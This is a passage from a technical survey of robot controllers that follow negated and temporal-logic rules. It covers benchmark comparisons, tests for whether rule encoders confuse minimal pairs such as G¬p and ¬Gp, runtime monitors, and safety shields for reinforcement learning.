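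On a physical arm, the unmodified π0.5 succeeded in 229 of 250 affirmative trials and 31 of 250 negated ones. NegaAlign raised the number of negated successes to 222, again on the five negated instructions used in training. The modified robot still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 trials when directly asked for it, so it had not just learned to avoid knives. When told to hand over "a piece of tableware, but not the knife", it succeeded in 37 of 50 trials. The published counts do not separate the 13 failures into those where it handed over the knife, which could endanger the recipient, and those where it fumbled the spoon.

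### Longer rules

Controllers that take temporal-logic rules must handle deeper nesting than these instructions contain. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo and colleagues compared five such controllers with the same policy architecture and amount of training. LTL2Action and RAD embeddings encode the whole remaining rule, while DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL take subgoals as input. The fifth, a 2023 method called GCRL-LTL, searches the automaton for a path of subgoals.

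The tests used a grid of letters, a wheeled robot among coloured zones, and a robot arm whose gripper moves between coloured regions. "Familiar" formulas resemble those in training, while "longer" ones have more subgoals and deeper nesting. Each table cell gives the success rate, then the violation rate, in per cent. The remaining runs timed out.

| Method | Letters, familiar | Letters, longer | Zones, familiar | Zones, longer | Arm, familiar | Arm, longer |
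|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 / 13 | 1 / 23 | 58 / 21 | 4 / 40 | 37 / 13 | 0 / 53 |
| RAD embeddings | 91 / 8 | 79 / 11 | 92 / 6 | 69 / 15 | 96 / 1 | 75 / 2 |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 / 7 | 66 / 10 | 85 / 9 | 63 / 11 | 90 / 10 | 82 / 17 |
| DeepLTL | 83 / 3 | 70 / 3 | 84 / 9 | 71 / 13 | 98 / 1 | 95 / 2 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 / 0 | 94 / 0 | 98 / 1 | 96 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop on longer formulas to representations that do not generalise. But longer formulas give a controller more opportunities to fail, even if it represents each subgoal equally well. The familiar formulas contain 2.6 subgoals on average, and the longer ones five. If each subgoal has the same independent chance of success, a controller that completes a share s of the familiar formulas should complete about s^(5/2.6) of the longer ones. The next table compares this estimate with the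 actual result.

| Method | Letters, expected and actual | Zones, expected and actual | Arm, expected and actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 36, 1 | 35, 4 | 15, 0 |
| RAD embeddings | 83, 79 | 85, 69 | 92, 75 |
| GCRL-LTL | 59, 66 | 73, 63 | 82, 82 |
| DeepLTL | 70, 70 | 72, 71 | 96, 95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 96, 94 | 96, 96 | 100, 100 |

The number of subgoals accounts for nearly the whole drop for DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, but not for LTL2Action's collapse or for about 16 percentage points of the drop for RAD embeddings with the zones and the arm. The estimate is rough, because subgoals differ in difficulty and a fixed time limit penalises slow controllers on long tasks. Still, the pattern fits the view that unfamiliar structure causes more trouble for embeddings of whole rules than for embeddings of subgoals.

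Guo and colleagues developed both GenZ-LTL and the benchmark, so an outside replication of GenZ-LTL's near-perfect results would be valuable. The method also has an advantage in these environments because the sensor readings split neatly by colour or letter.

### What counts as a violation

*One Subgoal at a Time*, the paper that introduced GenZ-LTL, contains an earlier comparison on 16 formulas. Guo and colleagues took eight from the DeepLTL paper and wrote eight others that were more complex. The cells again give success and violation rates in per cent.

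| Method | Letters, original | Letters, complex | Zones, original | Zones, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 62 / 7 | 24 / 20 | 57 / 17 | 12 / 17 |
| RAD embeddings | 90 / 4 | 82 / 7 | 94 / 4 | 70 / 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | 87 / 3 | 65 / 11 | 88 / 5 | 70 / 9 |
| DeepLTL | 87 / 0 | 76 / 1 | 91 / 4 | 87 / 3 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 99 / 1 | 98 / 1 |

The violation rate of zero for RAD embeddings on complex zone tasks is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because three of the four formulas begin with F ("eventually") and so cannot be violated in a finite run. For example, F(blue ∧ (¬yellow U green)) means "at some point, be in blue and then avoid yellow until green". A robot that enters yellow too early can return to blue and start again, so it has lost time without violating the rule.

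Seven of the 16 formulas are unbreakable in this sense, and DeepLTL, RAD embeddings and GenZ-LTL have violation rates of exactly zero on all seven. GCRL-LTL has rates of up to 15 per cent on them, so its evaluation probably also counts mistakes the robot could recover from.

On the four letter-grid formulas that a run can break, the average violation rates are:

- 27 per cent for LTL2Action;
- 11 per cent for RAD embeddings;
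- 8 per cent for GCRL-LTL;
- 2 per cent for DeepLTL;
- 0 for GenZ-LTL.

In both comparisons, controllers using RAD embeddings complete more letter-grid tasks than DeepLTL but also break more rules. DeepLTL's failures on these tasks are mostly time-outs. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on whether a designer cares more about safety or about finishing the task.

LTL2Action's performance depended heavily on the type of rule. It completed 75 per cent of runs on a plain chain of three "avoid this until that" steps, a rule close to its original training tasks. On a formula that mixed such steps with "eventually" and had more letters to avoid, it completed 20 per cent of runs and violated the rule in 47 per cent.

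### Standing prohibitions

Both comparisons also include rules that permanently prohibit something, such as "keep visiting blue and green, and never touch yellow or magenta". The table shows the violation rates from SpecRLBench as percentages.

| Task accompanying the prohibition | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, respond to an event | 47 | 21 | 1 |
| Letters, keep returning | 56 | 37 | 3 |
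| Zones, respond to an event | 44 | 32 | 5 |
| Zones, keep returning | 46 | 34 | 4 |
| Zones, eventually stay in one zone | 23 | 17 | 4 |
| Arm, respond to an event | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Arm, keep returning | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| Arm, eventually stay in one region | 18 | 3 | 0 |

These rates are much higher than those for tasks that end, but the runs are also much longer, so even a small risk per step adds up. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, these runs lasted 10,000 steps in the zone environment, ten times as long as in training. DeepLTL broke the prohibition on yellow and magenta in 39 per cent of them. If the risk is constant over time, that is 1 − 0.61^(1/10), or about 5 per cent, per thousand steps. On familiar zone tasks, DeepLTL's violation rate was 9 per cent, and its successful runs averaged under 300 steps. The results therefore do not suggest that DeepLTL handles "never" worse than "not until".

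Neither comparison reports results on these tasks for LTL2Action or RAD embeddings, the two methods that compress the whole remaining rule into a learned vector. We therefore have no violation rate for a standing prohibition from either method. The finite automata behind RAD embeddings cannot represent the recurring goals in these tasks. None of the formulas tested, for any method, has a negation in front of a temporal operator. Both comparisons test controllers on G¬p but not on ¬Gp, so they cannot show whether a controller confuses the two.

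### Misreading the rule or failing to carry it out

A violation can happen because the controller misinterpreted the rule, interpreted it correctly but took a risk, or steered badly. SpecRLBench takes the atomic propositions directly from the simulator, which rules out faulty detectors as a cause. For DeepLTL, GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL, a program computes the set of situations each step forbids, which also rules out a misplaced negation. DeepLTL can still misinterpret these sets. DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL also rely on thresholds to decide what to avoid, and the right threshold may vary from rule to rule.

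Motor control is unlikely to explain failures in the letter grid, because the agent sees the whole grid and only has to move one square up, down, left or right. LTL2Action violates 23 per cent of the longer rules there and completes 1 per cent, so the cause is almost certainly in reading the rule or planning a route.

For the other environments, Guo and colleagues kept the rules fixed and changed the robot. Success fell and violations rose from a simple point robot to a car to a four-legged walker, and also when a camera replaced distance sensors. Since the rules were the same, the extra failures came from the harder control or sensing problem. Some may still reflect poorer learning of the rules, because each robot needed its own training, and a policy that has to spend most of its training learning to walk may learn less about the rules.

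Some violations also come from risk-taking. In one test, Guo and colleagues placed the forbidden zone between the robot and its goal. A version of GenZ-LTL that received the subgoal as a plain list of bits, without the simplified sensor readings, still violated the rule less often than DeepLTL. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower violation rate to GenZ-LTL's explicit safety constraint.

Time-outs are just as ambiguous. When the rule was "avoid yellow until you reach either magenta or a place that is both blue and green", and the blue and green zones did not overlap, the other controllers tended to get stuck pursuing the impossible option. They had the correct rule and could move well enough, but could not abandon a subgoal. In tasks that required several robots to be in certain zones at the same time, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69 per cent of runs and violated the rule in 1 per cent. Nearly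 all its failures were time-outs, and its robots could not communicate.

The figures for LTL2Action and RAD embeddings on the zones and arm tasks are the hardest to interpret, because these tests combine a learned encoder with a demanding control task. LTL2Action broke 40 per cent of the longer zone rules. In the published rates, clipping the edge of a forbidden zone counts the same as driving straight to its centre. NegaBench pairs each negated instruction with affirmative ones that require the same skills, which makes it possible to tell whether most of its failures come from the negation or from a lack of skill. Neither comparison of temporal-logic controllers includes a similar check.

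## Testing an encoder and checking the controller against the original rule

A developer can test whether an encoder has lost a particular distinction with a set of short formulas and an exact equivalence checker. Any test will miss some confusions, but a program that evaluates the original formula while the robot runs can limit the damage they cause.

### A suite of minimal pairs

Each row of the table contains two rules that differ by one small edit and a trace that violates the first rule but satisfies the second. "Nothing" means that none of the rule's propositions is true.

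| Edit | First rule | Second rule | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of ¬ and G | G¬p | ¬Gp | p once, then nothing |
| Order of F and G | FGp | GFp | p at every other moment |
| Width of the negation | G(¬a ∧ b) | G¬(a ∧ b) | nothing at any moment |
| Swapped arguments of "until" | ¬a U b | ¬b U a | a, then b, then nothing |
| Dropped conjunct | Fc ∧ G¬p | Fc | p, then c, then nothing |

In every row except the fourth, the first rule is stricter, so the dangerous mistake is to follow the second in its place. In the fourth row, neither rule implies the other, so following either rule in place of the other can break the intended one.

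The developer should fill these templates with every zone defined for the robot and also place them inside larger rules, because an encoder may separate G¬p from ¬Gp when they stand alone but not inside F(b ∧ …). The suite also needs pairs of equivalent formulas, such as G¬p and ¬Fp, because an encoder that only stored the formula's text would otherwise pass.

Human mistakes are a good source of further pairs. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports four rounds of surveys over two years on how researchers and learners misunderstand LTL formulas. *Identifying and Explaining (Non-)Equivalence of First-Order Logic Formulas* (Vehlken, Zeume and colleagues, 2026) studies students' attempts to write first-order formulas. Typical errors include missing a negation and reversing an implication. Another is writing "for all" in place of "there exists", which corresponds to confusing G with F in LTL.

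### Labelling the pairs exactly

Labelling by eye is unreliable. For example, (a U b) U a looks very different from b U a, but the two are equivalent. Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas*, a documentation page for a software library that handles LTL and automata, uses this pair as its example. For formulas f and g, the check works as follows:

1. Build automata for f, ¬f, g and ¬g.
2. Combine the automata for f and ¬g into one that accepts exactly the traces satisfying f and violating g.
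3. Do the same for g and ¬f.
4. If neither combination accepts any trace, f and g are equivalent.

When f is G¬p and g is ¬Gp, the first combination accepts nothing and the second accepts the one-hazard trace. The check therefore also shows which rule is stricter, and any trace that a combination accepts can serve as a test case.

Two different formulas may require the same behaviour in a particular building. For example, "reach a" and "reach a ∧ ¬b" require the same behaviour when zones a and b never overlap. Vehlken and colleagues handle such background facts by testing equivalence only in situations where the facts hold. For LTL, a developer can add G¬(a ∧ b) to both formulas before running the check.

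Checking equivalence should be practical for short rules, even though LTL equivalence is PSPACE-complete. No algorithm can decide first-order equivalence in every case, but a theorem prover settled all 125,970 pairs that Vehlken and colleagues collected. Spot's check does not cover STL. If an STL rule has bounded time windows and the robot samples its signals at fixed steps, a developer can expand the rule into finitely many comparisons and give those to a constraint solver.

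### Why the average is not enough

Suppose the suite contains 100 pairs and the developer compares the encoder's similarities with the exponential kernel scores described earlier. On 99 pairs the encoder is off by 0.02. The last pair is G¬p and ¬Gp for the red zone, with a kernel score of 0.38, and the encoder gives both rules the same vector, which makes their similarity 1. The average error is

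(99 × 0.02 + 0.62) / 100 = 0.026.

This is lower than the 0.034 that Candussio and colleagues measured on equivalent formulas, yet no policy that reads the encoder's vectors can obey both rules about the red zone. The problem is visible in the largest error, which is 0.62.

Even the largest error can be misleadingly small if the kernel scores two inequivalent rules as similar. With a hazard at one step in a thousand, the kernel score for this pair is 0.91, so an encoder that gives both rules the same embedding has an error of only 0.09. A safer test uses the exact labels and reports both the highest similarity among inequivalent pairs and the lowest among equivalent pairs. If the first number is higher than the second, the encoder places some pair of inequivalent rules closer together than some pair of equivalent ones.

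Real encoders come close to collapse. *NSFL* gives the example of an encoder that scored 0.26 for "dog but not giraffe" and 0.27 for "dog and giraffe".

Models can also rank differently on average and in extreme cases. Of the two decoders that Candussio and colleagues trained longest, the larger did better at the median but worse at the 99th percentile. Someone choosing by the median would therefore have picked the model with the more serious failures.

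Testing a random sample of pairs gives limited assurance about the worst case. An encoder that collapses 1 per cent of all pairs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 300 random pairs (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). For short rules about a known list of zones, the developer can test every pair instead.

### Training on the pairs the encoder confuses

A hard negative is a training example that closely resembles another but has a different meaning. *Neuro-Symbolic Contrastive Learning for Cross-domain Inference* (2025) makes hard negatives for logical arguments by altering a premise or the conclusion. Its loss rewards an encoder for placing an example nearer to an equivalent one than to the altered version. For a single rule with one equivalent rewrite and one negative, the loss reduces to

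−log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ)) ),

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity to the rewrite, s⁻ is the similarity to the negative, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to the difference.

For the rule G¬p and its rewrite ¬Fp, with s⁺ = 1 and τ = 0.05, using an unrelated rule with s⁻ = 0 as the negative gives a loss of about 0.000000002, so the encoder learns practically nothing from the comparison. The loss is 0.51 if the negative is ¬Gp with s⁻ = 0.98. Most random negatives are unrelated rules, which is why an encoder can train on millions of formulas without learning to separate a minimal pair.

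A generator should run the equivalence check on every swapped formula, because some swaps leave the meaning unchanged. Exchanging the first two operators of GFGp gives FGGp, and both are equivalent to FGp. Treating such pairs as negatives would train the encoder to separate equivalent rules.

Adding swapped pairs to Candussio and colleagues' training batches would not be enough either. Their loss trains the encoder to make the similarity between two formulas' embeddings match the kernel score, so where the kernel gives G¬p and ¬Gp a score of 0.91, more examples would train the encoder to keep them close. The developer would have to change the target for such pairs or sample more trajectories with hazards.

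The evidence that training on operator swaps works is indirect. None of the temporal-logic encoders described earlier was deliberately trained on them. Text encoders improved on NevIR after similar training but got worse at ordinary search, and the one also tested on ExcluIR did not improve on it. The matched flights in the drone experiment contrasted trajectories rather than formulas. A developer who trains on swaps should therefore hold some kinds of edit out of training, much as the test of operator order holds out zones, and check whether the encoder improves on those edits too.

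### Decoding the vector and comparing formulas

A round trip tests one rule at a time. A decoder produces a formula from the embedding alone, and the equivalence checker compares that formula with the original. Candussio and colleagues' larger decoder needs about one second per vector, so a robot could run this check on each new rule and reject any that fail. An exact check would also catch differences that appear only on rare trajectories, which their own evaluation on sampled trajectories could miss.

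Yalcinkaya and colleagues checked their English instructions with an exact round trip. This tests the wording but not the Qwen3 vector that the policy later receives, because nothing decodes that vector. The procedure may also never finish, since the language model may not find a wording that translates back exactly.

A round trip can fail because of a decoder error, so a failure does not establish that the encoder lost the distinction. A single success can also mislead. A decoder trained mostly on prohibitions may output G¬p whenever the vector indicates the red zone, and would then get G¬p right even if the vector did not distinguish it from ¬Gp. The developer should therefore test both members of each pair. If a deterministic decoder recovers both G¬p and ¬Gp correctly, their vectors must differ, since identical vectors would have produced identical formulas.

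Even two successful round trips do not show that the policy uses the difference. The decoder and the policy are separate networks, and training may have made the decoder sensitive to a tiny difference that has no effect on the policy. Disconnecting the policy from the rule input would not change the result of any round trip. In a milder, real case, the added layers in the partly trained version of π0.5 recognised negation, but the robot still failed most negated instructions.

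Only the policy's behaviour can show whether it uses the rule. The developer can run the controller in scenes where the two rules call for different actions and evaluate the original formula on the results. A more aggressive method is falsification, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as a search for an input on which the system violates its specification. With STL, the developer can search for the starting position that gives the lowest robustness, though finding no violation does not prove that none exists.

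### Monitoring the original formula

A runtime monitor reads the labels at each step and tracks the original rule with an automaton or by rewriting the formula, so an encoding error cannot affect its verdict. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses automata that recognise bad prefixes, which are finite records that cannot be extended to satisfy the rule. Every safety formula has such an automaton. The one for G¬p needs only two states, "open" and "violated".

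The two example rules behave very differently under a monitor. Suppose the robot starts in the red zone and leaves at the third step.

| Step | Robot | G¬p | ¬Gp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in the red zone | violated | open |
| 2 | in the red zone | violated | open |
| 3 | outside | violated | fulfilled |

Because ¬Gp has no bad prefixes, a monitor can never report a breach of it. If the robot parks in the red zone forever, the verdict stays "open". A deadline fixes this, because "leave the red zone within 30 seconds" is a safety rule, and the monitor can report a breach if the robot is still there when the time runs out.

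For G¬p, the alarm comes at the first hazard, when the robot is already in the red zone, so preventing the breach requires looking ahead.

### Blocking actions before they break the rule

A shield is a program that stops a controller from taking actions that could lead to a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two designs. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the controller choose first and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

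To find the safe actions, a program combines the rule's automaton with a model of the environment and works backwards:

1. Mark every state in which the robot has already broken the rule.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the robot does, the environment could move it to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more states.
4. Allow an action only if it cannot lead to a marked state.

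Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone in the wind. A cell beside a building is dangerous if the wind could push the drone into the building whichever way it flies, so the shield keeps the drone out of that cell. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the combined model, and a rule-conditioned controller needs a new computation for each new rule.

Suppose the encoder confuses G¬p with ¬Gp, and the policy directs the robot straight through the red zone under G¬p. The shield blocks each action that would take the robot in. The robot may find a detour, or it may stand at the edge of the zone until time runs out. In either case, the encoding error reduces performance before it affects safety.

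This protection covers only what the rule prohibits. If the encoder drops "eventually reach c", the shield cannot make the robot go there. It can only block moves that would make reaching c impossible, such as flying on until the battery is too low to get there. For ¬Gp, a shield can keep a robot that starts in the red zone away from corners it could never leave, but it cannot make the robot leave the zone.

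Shields can also hide a bad encoder. A test that counts only violations will find none, so the developer should also record how often the shield intervenes for each rule. Frequent interventions under G¬p suggest that the policy is not following the rule. Training with a shield may even cause the problem, because the policy can do well without learning a prohibition that the shield always enforces. Penalizing each blocked action would restore the incentive to learn it.

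In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a second drone could try to cause a collision. The shielded agent never violated the safety rule during training and learned the delivery task in a fraction of the time that an unshielded agent needed. Avoiding the other drone was most of the difficulty, and the shield handled that.

### What the guarantee assumes

The labels have to be correct, as they do for controllers that compile the rule. If a policy and a shield rely on the same faulty camera, both fail, so adding a separate sensor for the most important hazards would be sensible.

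The robot must also have a safe action available. If it is already sliding towards the red zone, blocking its choices will not help. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the safe region. If no safe course exists from the start, the designer has to relax the requirement.

Finally, the shield needs a correct model of what actions lead to. Designers often have to estimate this model from data, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address that case. Suppose 100 trials of a move beside the red zone never ended inside it. The estimated risk is zero, but a 95 per cent confidence interval of the type they use extends to 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or about 3.6 per cent. After 1,000 trials with no entry into the zone, the upper limit is 0.4 per cent. They design their shield for the worst case within such intervals and prove that it keeps the risk below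 the chosen limit if the intervals contain the true values.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. Shields built from plain estimates often missed the required safety level when data were scarce. The robust shields met it but lowered rewards, and in one version of Pacman they could not be built from the smallest samples. Each measurement used only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

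Shielding is harder when designers accept a small risk, as many do because a shield that rules out every accident may leave the robot nothing to do. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that may fail with a probability of at most 10 per cent over four steps and can take a tempting action that has a 10 per cent risk of failure. A common type of shield allows an action if caution afterwards would keep the risk over the remaining steps within the limit. It therefore allows the tempting action every time, and an agent that takes it at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

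Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield of the usual kind can enforce a risk limit and also leave every safe policy unrestricted. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a fatal action and a harmless one, under a risk limit of 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms, whichever it is, stays within the limit. A shield that leaves all such policies unrestricted has to allow the fatal action in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that takes it in both, and the agent is then certain to die.

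Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nevertheless prove that, under certain assumptions, their shield is safe and lets the agent earn almost as much reward as any safe policy could. The results are compatible because their agent has to divide its risk allowance in advance. Before the coin toss, it can assign the whole allowance to the first room and none to the second. The shield then blocks the fatal action in the second room.

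Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) extend shields to rules with deadlines in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*. Their method enforces STL tasks throughout learning, including timed visits to targets that move in unknown ways. It uses control barrier functions, which restrict a robot's actions so that it cannot leave an allowed region. They have demonstrated the method in simulation.

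Building a shield still takes specialist work. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TEMPEST is the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Realistic models contain many details irrelevant to safety, and removing them without losing the shield's guarantee requires considerable expertise in symbolic modelling.
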